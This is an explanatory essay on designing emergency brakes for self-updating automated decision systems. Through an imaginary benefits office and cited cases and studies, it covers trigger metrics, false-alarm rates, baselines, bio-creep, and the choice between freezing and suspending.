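# Emergency brakes for automated decision systems: choosing triggers, false-alarm rates and whether to freeze or suspend

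## What an emergency brake on a self-updating system does

An emergency brake for an automated decision system is a rule, fixed in advance, that stops the system's updates or its decisions when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It is most needed when the system uses a self-updating model, which its operator retrains or adjusts on new data while it is in use. Companies use such models for tasks such as ranking news feeds and flagging fraudulent payments. In March 2026 Cursor, the maker of a coding tool, described how it trained its Composer model on customers' live sessions and produced a new version as often as every five hours. A model that changes this often can get worse without anyone having meant to change it, and it can make many decisions before a person checks it.

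Statisticians have long studied the core of this problem, which they call change detection. The task is to tell, from observations as they arrive, whether the process producing them has changed. With any given method, faster detection means more false alarms. A self-updating model makes the task harder because its operator constantly changes it on purpose, so the detection rule has to distinguish harmful changes from intended ones.

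The example throughout is an imaginary benefits office. Its system decides 1,000 applications a day, and the office retrains the model every night. Normally 5% of the decisions, or 50 a day, are wrong, and each error becomes known 14 days after the decision. Then a fault raises the error rate to 7%, or 70 wrong decisions a day, 20 more than usual. The example uses a modest fault because people would notice a severe one, such as refusing every application, without statistics.

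### From an application to a new version of the model

Suppose an application arrives on a Monday. The system collects the applicant's declared income, household size and earnings on record with the tax agency, and turns them into a row of numbers, which engineers call features. The model uses these to compute a score, such as the probability that the applicant is eligible, and the system compares the score with a cut-off to grant or refuse the application. It stores the row, the score and the decision. Two weeks later, the office learns whether the decision was right, and the system adds the stored row, now with the correct answer attached, to the data for that night's retraining. Retraining produces a new version of the model, which the system tests on cases held back for that purpose. If the new version does well enough, it replaces the current one the next morning.

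Large companies have worked this way for years. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) described the same loop at Meta. The company retrained its models every few hours or days, depending on the model, and replaced the old version once the new one passed a check on held-out cases.

The two-week wait is the label delay, the time between a decision and learning whether it was right. Some systems wait longer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, and of a loan default only months after it made the loan. The delay means that a brake runs on what *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of those three responses to a failing model, calls two clocks. Anything computed from outcomes lags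 by the full delay, while a check on the incoming data can react at once. If the benefits office's fault begins on day 1, the first outcomes from that day arrive on day 15. By then the system has made 14 × 20 = 280 extra wrong decisions, and the office has not been able to count any of them. Changing the threshold cannot remove this delay for a brake that depends on outcomes alone.

### Where faults get in

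A bad update occurs when the retraining run goes wrong and turns sound data into a worse model, perhaps because somebody changed a setting. A software error can also occur outside the model, in the code that feeds it or carries out its decisions. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, described one such error. Its bot-detection model scores every request according to whether a machine or a person sent it, using a file of features that the company regenerates every five minutes. On 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions filled that file with duplicate entries and doubled its size. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed because the file exceeded its limit of 200 features. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers with rules for blocking bots would have turned away many genuine visitors.

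Cloudflare was refreshing an input file, not retraining the model, but any fast update loop carries the same danger that one mistake spreads everywhere within minutes. The older software's failure also seems to me the harder one to design a brake for, because it produced scores of zero, which are valid and so harder to detect than a crash.

The remaining two faults, drift and data corruption, come in through the data and are easy to confuse because they can produce the same numbers. Drift is a real change in the cases or in how they relate to the right decision, while data corruption is a fault in the input data that does not reflect any change in the world. Suppose the recorded earnings of the office's applicants drop by a third in a week. If a large employer has closed, the drop is drift. The applicants are poorer, more of them qualify, and the model ought to learn this. But the data would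 be corrupted if the link to the tax agency had broken and the system was filling in zero for every record it could not find, since the applicants would be as well off as before.

Leest and colleagues simulated such a pair with data from a music streaming service, where a model predicts which subscribers will leave. In one version, users really listened less. In the other, a failed match between two tables set their recorded activity to zero. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, without using fresh outcomes. A method that assumes a real change in the users was off by 0.01 on average when the change was real and by 0.16 when it was a recording failure. A method that assumes a recording failure was off by 0.05 when there was one and by 0.41 when the change was real. Assuming that performance had not changed gave errors of 0.12 for the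 real change and 0.09 for the recording failure. On this dataset, then, a wrong guess about the cause led to larger errors than ignoring the shift.

Drift can also occur when the applicants have not changed. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2025) examines how automated cancellations of job seekers' payments continued in Australia after the law had changed but the software had not. The correct decision for the same case was now different, and a self-updating model could have learned it only from outcomes judged under the new law.

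A self-updating system should therefore adapt to drift but not to corrupted data. Sadeghian and colleagues call adapting to corrupted data "an error rather than a repair", and add that a detector watching only the error rate may be unable to distinguish drift from corruption. Adapting to corrupted data can also harm the model after the fault is fixed. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an app release in which the sound does not work. The ranking model performs badly while the audio data are wrong, so engineers retrain it on those data. Once the sound is repaired, the model performs badly again because it has adjusted to an app without sound.

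Label delay prolongs this. Suppose the benefits office's link to the tax agency is down from day 1 to day 10. Decisions recover as soon as staff repair it. But the rows from those ten days enter the nightly retraining only when their outcomes arrive, from day 15 to day 24, so the model starts learning from the broken records when staff think the problem is over. An operator who halts updates before day 15, or removes the bad rows, avoids this second round of damage.

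### Why approval and alerts are not enough

The nightly loop already reviews each new version on held-out cases before it takes over. The brake applies to the system in operation, whatever the review concluded. This matters because a review can pass a bad version. Shankar and colleagues explain that engineers at Meta often needed longer to repair a data fault than the interval between two retraining runs, and that the held-out cases came from the same faulty data as the training cases. A model trained on that data can therefore score well in the review despite the fault.

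Companies therefore check the data as well as the model. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) describes a system Google built for this, which hundreds of its product teams used. Such a check becomes a brake when crossing its threshold automatically stops the update, rather than just sending an alert that depends on people reading it. Meta's engineers used to get an alert whenever the share of filled-in values for a feature dropped by more than 30%. So many of these alerts were false that the engineers silenced them and eventually gave up the method.

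On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital had warnings of a fault in its trading system but no automatic way to stop it. Defective old code on one of its servers kept sending orders to the stock market. According to the US securities regulator's order on the case, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic e-mails naming the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Senior staff later saw the positions growing on a monitoring tool, but the tool did not display the limits, and Knight had not connected it to order entry. In about 45 minutes the system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group, but not for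 the router that sent these orders.

An alarm is the signal that a threshold was crossed, and a halt is the stop that follows. Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm, so it doesn't include the time from the alarm to the halt. At Cloudflare, an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after customers began to see errors, but the company didn't stop sending out new feature files until 14:24. Almost all of the delay came between the alarm and the halt, while staff looked for the cause and for a time suspected an attack. A rule fixed in advance can remove most of that interval, but it will sometimes stop a healthy system. A false alarm is an alarm raised when the system had not become harmfully worse, and a false halt is a halt in the same circumstances.

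### Freezing and suspending

An emergency brake can freeze the system or suspend it. Freezing stops updates and lets the last approved version make the decisions. That version is the most recent stored copy of the model and its settings that passed a defined review. Suspending stops automated decisions and hands the cases to a fallback, which may be staff, fixed rules or a default outcome.

Freezing a self-updating system means stopping its updates and restoring the last approved version, and an operator can do one and forget the other. If a bad update has reached the benefits office's system and the office only switches off retraining, the bad version stays in use and goes on making its 20 extra errors a day. Cloudflare took the two steps separately. It stopped the new files at 14:24, tested an old one, and had a correct file running across its network at 14:30, when most traffic recovered.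 Stopping the updates is enough only when the system is already running the last approved version.

If the office approves every version that passes the nightly check, the last approved version is usually last night's. After a week of corrupted records, it may be as bad as the one it replaces. An older version is not necessarily safer. During its crisis, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old code was still on those servers, and they began to malfunction like the eighth.

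Australia's payments system is a real example of suspension in a benefits setting, though officials ordered it and no preset threshold was involved. The Commonwealth Ombudsman dates the pause of one group of cancellation decisions to 24 September 2024. In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published that December, the country's employment department, DEWR, announced that payment reductions and cancellations remained paused and would not resume until it was clear that the process complied with the law. Meanwhile, people keep their payments by default. That default is tolerable for cancellations, but the imaginary office decides new applications, so its default would be to pay everyone or to pay no one, and neither is a good option for long.

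### The four choices

Before any fault occurs, the office has to choose a trigger metric, the measurement that triggers the brake. It cares about confirmed errors, but it learns of them two weeks late. The share of applications with missing tax records is available the same morning, but it may change when nothing harmful has happened.

If errors occur independently, the number on a normal day averages 50, with a standard deviation of about 7 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95). A threshold of 55 errors would therefore set off the alarm on roughly one normal day in four. A threshold of 80 would almost never cause a false alarm, but it would catch the 7% fault on only about one day in eight.

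The office also has to choose how to test the rule before relying on it. It can run a back-test, which replays past data to show when the brake would have fired, but it must decide which months to replay, which past faults the rule should have caught, and how many false alarms would be enough to reject it. The replay requires records of which data the system had on each day and which outcomes had not yet arrived.

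The brake can respond with a freeze or a suspension. A freeze causes little disruption and works well against a bad update, but it doesn't help when the link to the tax agency breaks, because the older version would read the same zeros. A suspension takes the model out of the decision whatever the cause, but the office must then decide 1,000 applications a day some other way.

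## What to measure: outcomes, substitutes and data checks

Confirmed errors are the most direct trigger metric for the benefits office, but they arrive two weeks late. Faster metrics rely on indirect signs of error, such as changes in input data, decisions or complaints. Before relying on one, the office has to know which faults it misses and which harmless changes cause false alarms.

### Confirmed errors

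Even a rise in confirmed errors does not necessarily mean the model has got worse. If the office audits its decisions more thoroughly, it will find more errors in decisions of the same quality. The error rate also rises in a month with many self-employed applicants, because their earnings are hard to establish, but no earlier version of the model would have done better on them.

The error rate can also stay level while decisions get worse, because some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the office's 50 daily errors are 25 wrong grants and 25 wrong refusals, and it counts a wrong refusal as five times as bad as a wrong grant. The daily harm score is then 25 × 5 + 25 × 1 = 150. An update that causes ten more wrong refusals and ten fewer wrong grants a day leaves the number of errors at 50 but raises the score to 35 × 5 + 15 × 1 = 190. A brake triggered by this score can catch the change,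 provided the office has set the weights beforehand.

A fault may also hurt only one group. If 100 of the 1,000 daily applicants are self-employed and their error rate triples from 5% to 15%, the office makes ten more errors a day. The total rises from 50 to 60, but chance alone produces a total that high on roughly one normal day in twelve. Among the self-employed, errors rise from 5 to 15, which is more than four standard deviations above normal. Monitoring groups separately causes more false alarms. With 20 groups, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm on a normal day, at least one group sets off an alarm on 18% of normal days if the groups vary independently. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Seventeen offered ways to monitor fairness or related concerns, but the reviewers list getting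 practitioners to use them as an unsolved problem.

### Metrics available sooner

Data checks come first, because they can run before the system decides anything. They count missing values, impossible values and columns with the same value in every row, and they are the quickest way to catch a broken link or a failed match between tables. A similar check on the model's output would have caught the fault in Cloudflare's older software, which gave every request a score of zero. The checks have to run on the data as it arrives, because once the system has filled a gap with a zero, a lost tax record looks like an applicant with no earnings. They miss values that are wrong but plausible, such as weekly earnings sent by the tax agency in a field that used to hold monthly ones. Some harmless changes will set them off, such as a new form that makes a question optional or a public holiday on which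 the agency sends no updates.

The approval rate is available at the end of the day. If the office normally grants 600 of its 1,000 daily applications, chance moves that number by about 15 from day to day. Twenty extra wrong grants would be hard to notice, and ten wrong grants with ten wrong refusals would leave the number unchanged. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in lending, where two shifts among applicants can offset each other and leave the average predicted risk unchanged. So the approval rate is mainly useful for detecting gross failures, such as granting everything. A recession or a more generous law will also change it.

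The scores behind the decisions are more sensitive than the decisions themselves, since they can shift before any case crosses the cut-off. But retraining a model may change the distribution of its scores without changing any decisions.

Appeals and staff overrides are slower, taking days or weeks, but they come from people who know something about the case, so they can reveal a fault that leaves the data looking normal, such as software that still applies a repealed law. They undercount mistakes in people's favour, because hardly anyone appeals against a benefit granted by mistake. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), a catalogue of substitutes for late outcomes, adds that policy changes, seasons and staffing also affect these numbers. A clearer leaflet on how to appeal could also change the number of appeals.

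### The population stability index

To measure a shift in inputs or scores, banks commonly use the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst divides a variable into bands and compares each band's share of cases now, P, with its share in a reference period, q. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the formula, which adds up one term for each band j:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

A term is zero when the band's share has not changed. Otherwise it is positive, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign.

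Suppose 20% of the office's applicants normally have no earnings on record, 50% have low earnings and 30% have higher earnings. One day the link to the tax agency fails for a quarter of the people with earnings, and the system enters zero for these 200 applicants.

| Earnings on record | Reference share (q) | Share today (P) | (P − q) × ln(P / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 0.1386 |
| Low | 50% | 37.5% | 0.0360 |
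| Higher | 30% | 22.5% | 0.0216 |
| Sum (PSI) | | | 0.1962 |

Du Pisanie and colleagues quote a rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold at 0.2. The change at the office counts as small under either rule. Yet if half of the 200 applicants actually earn too much to qualify, the office is wrongly granting about 100 benefits a day on top of its usual 50 errors.

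Now suppose that the link works but a large employer has closed, and 333 extra people with no earnings apply. The shares are again 40%, 37.5% and 22.5%, so the index is again 0.196. People with no earnings are easy to assess, so suppose the model errs on 2% of them and on 5.75% of everyone else. This gives the usual 5% error rate with the usual mix of applicants, but 4.25% after the closure. The index is therefore the same after the link failure, which triples the error rate, as after the closure, which lowers it. The number of applications would distinguish the two cases here, since it is 1,333 after the closure and 1,000 after the link failure.

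An input shift doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions, because the model may handle the new mix of cases as well as the old one, or better. The index also doesn't show whether the people changed or only the measurement. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a new lender that checks everybody's credit record for marketing purposes. Every customer then has one more enquiry on file, so a model that counts enquiries rates them all as riskier, though nobody's actual risk has changed.

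The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. With three bands and 1,000 applications a day, the index exceeds 0.006 by chance on only about one normal day in twenty. In an office with 20 applications a day, it would exceed 0.1 on roughly one normal day in three, and an empty band would make it infinite. Significance tests account for sample size, but with large samples they can flag changes that are almost certainly real but far too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues with 100,000 customers, a standard test gives a p-value of 0.15% when the share of men goes from 50% to 50.5%.

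Decisions can also get worse when the inputs have not shifted. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 online transactions, using metrics based on a fraud model's inputs, scores and confidence. When noise distorted three of the inputs, the combined metrics changed in all five monthly test periods. When Solozobov left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate, the metrics did not change in any period. The design guaranteed this second result, because the metrics received the same data as in an undisturbed run. The first result overstates how well the metrics would detect such noise in practice, because Solozobov compared each period with an undisturbed copy of itself, which operators do not have.

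### Late, missing and altered outcomes

Outcomes remain the best evidence of harm, but they have problems, including label delay, which matters more when the model keeps updating. By day 15, when the benefits office receives its first outcomes from day 1, it has replaced the model 14 times. If those outcomes show that the day 1 version was bad, the office still has to work out whether today's version is too.

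Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants and 40 of them default, its default rate is 5%. Suppose a bad update would have made it refuse 200 of those 800, including 180 who would have repaid. It would then have 600 customers and 20 defaults, a rate of 3.3%. The only error rate the lender can observe would improve even though it was turning away 180 good customers, so a brake triggered by a rising default rate would not fire.

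*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that testing a credit model on accepted applicants overstates its accuracy, because a model has already selected them as the least risky. The researchers could check this against a rare set of loans that a lender had approved at random. Random approval is expensive because more of the borrowers default, so the researchers offer a cheaper method that estimates accuracy on accepted and refused applicants together. It fills in the missing outcomes at random many times, using a prior estimate of the refused applicants' risk. Using this method to set the acceptance rate raised profit by about 8% in their experiments. Its drawback for a brake is that a fault may also spoil the prior estimate. The imaginary office doesn't face this problem, because it eventually learns whether its refusals were right.

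Finally, a decision can change the outcome the model predicted, which can make the model look better or worse than it is. If a hospital model warns of sepsis and prompt treatment prevents it, the warning looks false. If a bank charges a customer more because a model rates them as risky, the higher payments can push the customer into default and make the prediction look right. Exempting a small random group from the intervention would reveal this effect, but while that may be acceptable for loan pricing, it is not for sepsis treatment. The benefits office largely avoids this problem as well, since eligibility depends on the applicant's circumstances on the day of the application, which the decision cannot change.

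### Estimating errors with few or no labels

Researchers have tried to shorten the wait by estimating the error rate before the outcomes arrive. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for rising error, which needs the outcomes of new cases, by replacing those outcomes with a second model's predictions. The second model learns from past cases how badly the first tends to err on each kind of case.

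The second model's predictions are poor, so the researchers use them only to separate likely large errors from the rest. On past cases with known outcomes, they look for a cut-off that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a fifth of all flags. They then raise an alarm when the share of new cases above the cut-off has grown by more than chance would explain.

In a test on US census data, a model for each state was trained on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied to the other states' data from 2014 to 2018. The method detected 48% of the shifts that increased the model's error, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Alarms came an average of 427 cases after the shift. A simpler method, averaging the second model's predictions, detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

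The method's limit on false alarms holds only if wrongly flagged cases do not become more common after the shift. In the researchers' experiments, this condition held about half the time, and otherwise the increase was often less than one percentage point. I think missed faults are the bigger concern for the benefits office. The second model uses only the inputs, so a change in the law that does not alter them cannot affect its estimates. A broken tax link also gives both models the same false zeros. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a method that instead monitors disagreement between models and is designed to ignore harmless shifts, but its guarantees also depend on assumptions.

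Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid assumptions about the second model by obtaining a few true labels. In their experiments, each step supplies one case with a known answer and 15 without. A helper model predicts the answers, and the known answers show how far its predictions distort the error estimate. Suppose staff at the benefits office fully check 200 random applications and find that 6% of the decisions were wrong, while the helper's answers for the same applications would have given 3%. If the helper's answers imply an error rate of 4% on the thousands of unchecked applications, the corrected estimate is 4 + (6 − 3) = 7%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the helper is, and a good helper makes it less noisy.

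The monitor raises an alarm when a cautiously low estimate of the average error so far exceeds a cautiously high estimate of the normal error plus a tolerance. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to the pictures a model was classifying, and the true average error crossed the limit at step 600. The monitor with the helper raised the alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the true labels raised it at about step 800. A third monitor, which had no labels from the test period, never raised an alarm. In another experiment, a language model was given harder questions from step 200 onwards. The average error crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the helper and step 530 without it. The helper cut the delay by a fifth in the first experiment and by about an eighth in the second. By default, the researchers allowed up to a 25% chance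 of a false alarm over a whole run, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delays.

This method needs a fresh random sample of current cases, so the office can't use two-week-old outcomes or appeals. The average also runs from the start of monitoring, so a long healthy period can hide a new fault. If the office has 100 normal days at 5% and the error rate then jumps to 7%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 6%. The office could restart the average regularly, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

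### A set of metrics for the benefits office

The office cannot copy a proven combination. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live operation. A sensible rule is to let a metric trigger a halt if it measures harm directly or if harmless changes rarely set it off, and to use the others to alert staff to investigate.

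| Metric | Earliest sign of a fault that starts on day 1 | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, impossible or constant values | Day 1, before any decision | Halt if a key input fails for many applicants, otherwise alarm |
| Approval rate and scores | Day 1 | Halt if nearly every case gets the same result, otherwise alarm |
| Number of applications, and PSI of the main inputs | Day 1 | Alarm only |
| Errors in 20 random cases a day that staff check in full | Day 2 | Halt |
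| Staff overrides and appeals | Days to weeks | Alarm only |
| Confirmed errors, weighted by cost | Day 15 | Halt |
| Confirmed errors in each group | Day 15 | Halt for large groups, alarm for small ones |

The daily sample is limited to 20 cases because it relies on staff establishing the facts of each case within a day. That is too few to catch the modest fault early. If that fault raises the error rate to 7%, two weeks of checks would find about 20 errors in 280 cases instead of the usual 14, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. A severe fault would show up much sooner. If the error rate rises to 15%, as in the example of the lost tax records, three days of checks would find about nine errors in 60 cases instead of the usual three.

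The office can use an alarm from a weaker metric to decide when to check more cases. Solozobov similarly recommends asking for quicker verification of a sample of recent decisions when substitute metrics disagree. If the PSI for earnings jumps, the office might check 100 cases the next day. If the employer's closure caused the jump, staff would find about four errors, and the system could keep running and learn from the new applicants. If wrong earnings data had pushed the error rate to 15%, they would find about 15, enough to justify a halt almost two weeks before the first outcomes arrived.

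## What to compare against when the model keeps changing

A trigger metric needs a baseline, the value that counts as normal. If the benefits office never changed its model, it could use the error rate from the first few months. But the office retrains the model every night, so last month's error rate came from about 30 versions, and the office has to decide which of them today's version should match.

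The office could compare the live model with yesterday's version, with a rolling average of recent versions, or with a fixed version that passed a review. Suppose it can measure error rates exactly and tolerates a rate up to 0.5 percentage points above the baseline. An update that raises the rate from 5% to 7% overnight exceeds the limit whichever baseline the office uses.

A slow decline is harder to catch. Suppose each update adds only 0.2 points to the error rate. If the brake compares each version with yesterday's, every update passes, because 0.2 is below the 0.5-point limit. After ten updates the error rate has risen from 5% to 7%, and the office makes the same 20 extra wrong decisions a day as after the sudden fault, but the brake has never fired. If the brake instead compares each version with a fixed one that has a 5% error rate, it fires at the third update, when the error rate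 reaches 5.6%.

Comparing the live model against a rolling average catches some slow declines but misses others. If the error rate rises by d points with each update and the average covers the previous n versions, the live model's error rate settles at d × (n + 1) / 2 points above the average. An average over seven versions would catch the decline of 0.2 points per update, since the gap grows to 0.8 points. But if the rate rises by 0.02 points a night and the average covers 30 versions, the gap never exceeds 0.31 points, and the brake doesn't trigger for a year while the error rate climbs from 5% to 12.3%. A rolling average also stops revealing a sudden fault if nobody acts on it, because after 30 nights the average consists entirely of bad versions.

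This works only if the office keeps the same baseline. If it adopts each night's newly approved version as the baseline, it is again comparing with yesterday's version.

### Bio-creep

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. It can arise in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each newly approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, drugs can get steadily worse even though each passed its trial. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) applied the idea to self-updating models in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They considered the risk greater for these models because software is quick and easy to change.

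They simulated a manufacturer that kept proposing new versions of a diagnostic model, and several automatic rules for accepting them. The rules used sensitivity, the share of ill patients the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A new version was acceptable if neither measure was more than 5 points worse and at least one was better. The rules differed in which earlier versions they compared the new one with.

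In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Two accepted updates in a row therefore left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

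| Rule | Steady decline | Improvement, then alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest accepted version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every accepted version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the simulation of steady decline, comparing each proposal with the latest accepted version lost about 7 points, an effect called bio-creep. Comparing with the first version prevented this but did poorly in the other simulation. The first version's sensitivity was only about 70%, so once the model had reached 80%, a proposal at 75% still passed easily and the earlier gains were lost.

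Only the comparison with every accepted version did well in both. The rule in the table also limits the expected number of bad acceptances among recent updates. Each test is another chance for a bad version to pass by luck, so the rule uses part of a fixed error allowance on each one. This delays good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run under this rule, 77.1% when proposals were compared with the latest version, and 79.0% when the manufacturer could release everything untested.

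The rule also depends on a better version staying better. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions changed over time, the rule averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. Feng and colleagues concluded that their rules for limiting bad acceptances could not do so indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. As a possible solution, they suggested that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years and an automatic rule handle the updates in between.

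### Change control plans for medical devices

The simulations responded to a 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to let manufacturers update their models under a plan the agency had approved in advance. Feng and colleagues pointed out that the proposal contained no specific acceptance rules, and in December 2020 the FDA began a research project with Feng to develop some. According to the FDA's project page, *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, the agency had discussed these update plans only at a high level.

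FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. Other changes may still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The methods section of the 2024 edition covers performance evaluation, retraining and update procedures.

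This approach reduces the risk of bio-creep because a manufacturer has to commit to its tests before the first update and can't relax them one version at a time. Some risk remains, because small losses could still add up under a plan that compared each version only with the previous one. According to FDA slides on the statute, US law also allows such a plan only if the device remains safe and effective without any of the changes. The original version must therefore be good enough to keep using, and an operator's fixed baseline needs to be too.

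### Fixed versions age

A model that was good when it passed its review may be poor five years later if it is left unchanged. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, measured this on two sets of real data. One model predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. When it was left unchanged for ten years, its average loss, a measure of error, rose from 0.08 to 0.10. A model retrained every quarter and released without any test had an average loss of 0.075. The other model predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews from their text. A version trained only on reviews from January 2008 was off by an average of 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 stars at the end of ten years.

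As the fixed version ages, comparing against it makes the live model look better than it is. If drift has pushed the fixed version's error rate from 5% to 8%, a live model at 7% is one percentage point better but makes 20 more errors a day than the office once considered normal. The office could instead compare the live model with the 5% recorded at the time of the review, but that figure doesn't account for changes in the cases, so a month with many self-employed applicants could trigger the brake on a healthy model.

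### When the same errors train and test the model

A self-updating model learns from the same errors that can trigger a brake on confirmed errors. In *The Premise Is the Problem* (October 2026), Han, Li and colleagues examined what happens when one stream of errors is used for both purposes. They left three existing forecasting models unchanged and added a small learner that used recent errors to correct their forecasts. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps of a series such as electricity use, road traffic or weather.

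The monitor gave each forecast an error score, compared that score with earlier ones, and raised an alarm when unusually high scores accumulated. In its textbook form, such a monitor has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This guarantee holds only if the order of the scores carries no information, as if someone had shuffled them.

Overlapping forecasts violate that condition. If one forecast covers steps 1 to 96, the next covers steps 2 to 97, so the two share 95 outcomes. A single burst of noise can therefore raise up to 96 scores in a row, and the monitor counts each one as separate evidence.

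Han and colleagues isolated this effect with simulated data in which nothing was wrong. They ran the textbook monitor 60 times for 20,000 steps each. When every forecast had its own fresh outcomes, the monitor crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 runs, depending on how it randomly broke ties, which is in line with the average of 3 that a 5% limit allows. When successive forecasts shared outcomes, it crossed in 58 or 59 runs. The learner was switched off, so the overlap alone caused the extra crossings. Using only every 96th score, so that no two shared an outcome, restored the guarantee. On real data with no added faults, the same change to a version of the monitor reduced the number of runs with alarms from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11.

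The benefits office could make the same mistake without forecasting anything. If it computes a 14-day error rate every day, consecutive results share 13 days of data. One bad day affects 14 results, so 14 high results in a row may be evidence of only one bad day.

The learner's corrections also hid lasting changes from the monitor. When the researchers added a permanent shift to the data, the learner corrected for it within 96 steps. Over the first 960 steps, a monitor applied to the corrected forecasts raised no alarms in 45 runs. The same monitor, applied to the errors of the unchanged forecasting models, raised an alarm in 28 of the 45 runs and in none of 45 matching runs without the shift. The unchanged models' error scores were still 14 to 17 times their normal level after 2,000 steps.

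If the shift is genuine drift, adapting to it is correct, but the learner adapts just as readily to corrupted data. Suppose a fault in the office's case system starts recording some correct refusals as errors. Nightly retraining leads the model to grant such applications, and its recorded error rate returns to 5%. The office is now paying people who don't qualify, and its main metric looks normal. A frozen version would keep refusing these applications, so its recorded error rate would stay high and give staff a reason to investigate.

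A frozen model's errors are also an unreliable signal. On the real data, they crossed the textbook monitor's threshold in at least 39 of 45 runs with no learner involved, because real forecast errors tend to cluster. The alarms in the 28 runs showed only that something had changed, so staff would still have had to find out whether it mattered.

When the learner received outcomes only as they would arrive in practice, its forecasts were worse than the frozen models' in 29 of 30 tests. An operator who looked only at the corrected forecasts, without comparing them with the frozen models', would not have known that the learner was doing harm. Updating does not always do harm, since another team's method improved on the frozen models in all 12 tests that did not involve weather data.

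### Thresholds that learn

Some operators let the threshold adjust itself to keep the false-alarm rate steady as conditions change. The threshold then depends on recent data too, so a fault can shift it. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much it matters which cases are used to adjust the threshold.

They simulated a robot arm that attempted household tasks while the lighting, the objects or the camera position changed. A monitor gave each attempt a risk score between 0 and 1 and raised an alarm if the score crossed a threshold. The researchers aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10% among successful attempts. Their rule adjusted the threshold only after successful attempts, raising it by 0.045 if there had been an alarm and lowering it by 0.005 if there had not. With one false alarm in every ten successful attempts, the changes cancel out,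 since 9 × 0.005 = 0.045.

If the threshold also moves after failures, every correct alarm raises it as if the alarm had been false. The target then becomes alarms on 10% of all attempts. When a third of attempts fail, the rule can catch at most 30% of the failures, even if every alarm is correct. In the simulations, a threshold updated after every attempt flagged 29.4% of the failures, while one updated only after successes flagged 94.1%. The first had the lower false-alarm rate, 0.5% compared with 8.2%, so an operator looking only at false alarms would have preferred the rule that missed most failures.

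These figures come from the tasks the researchers used to design their method. In their wider tests, the better rule's false-alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The rule also requires prompt data on whether each attempt succeeded. The benefits office learns the outcomes two weeks late, so if it calculates a threshold from past data, it should add each day's figures only after the outcomes have shown that the day was normal.

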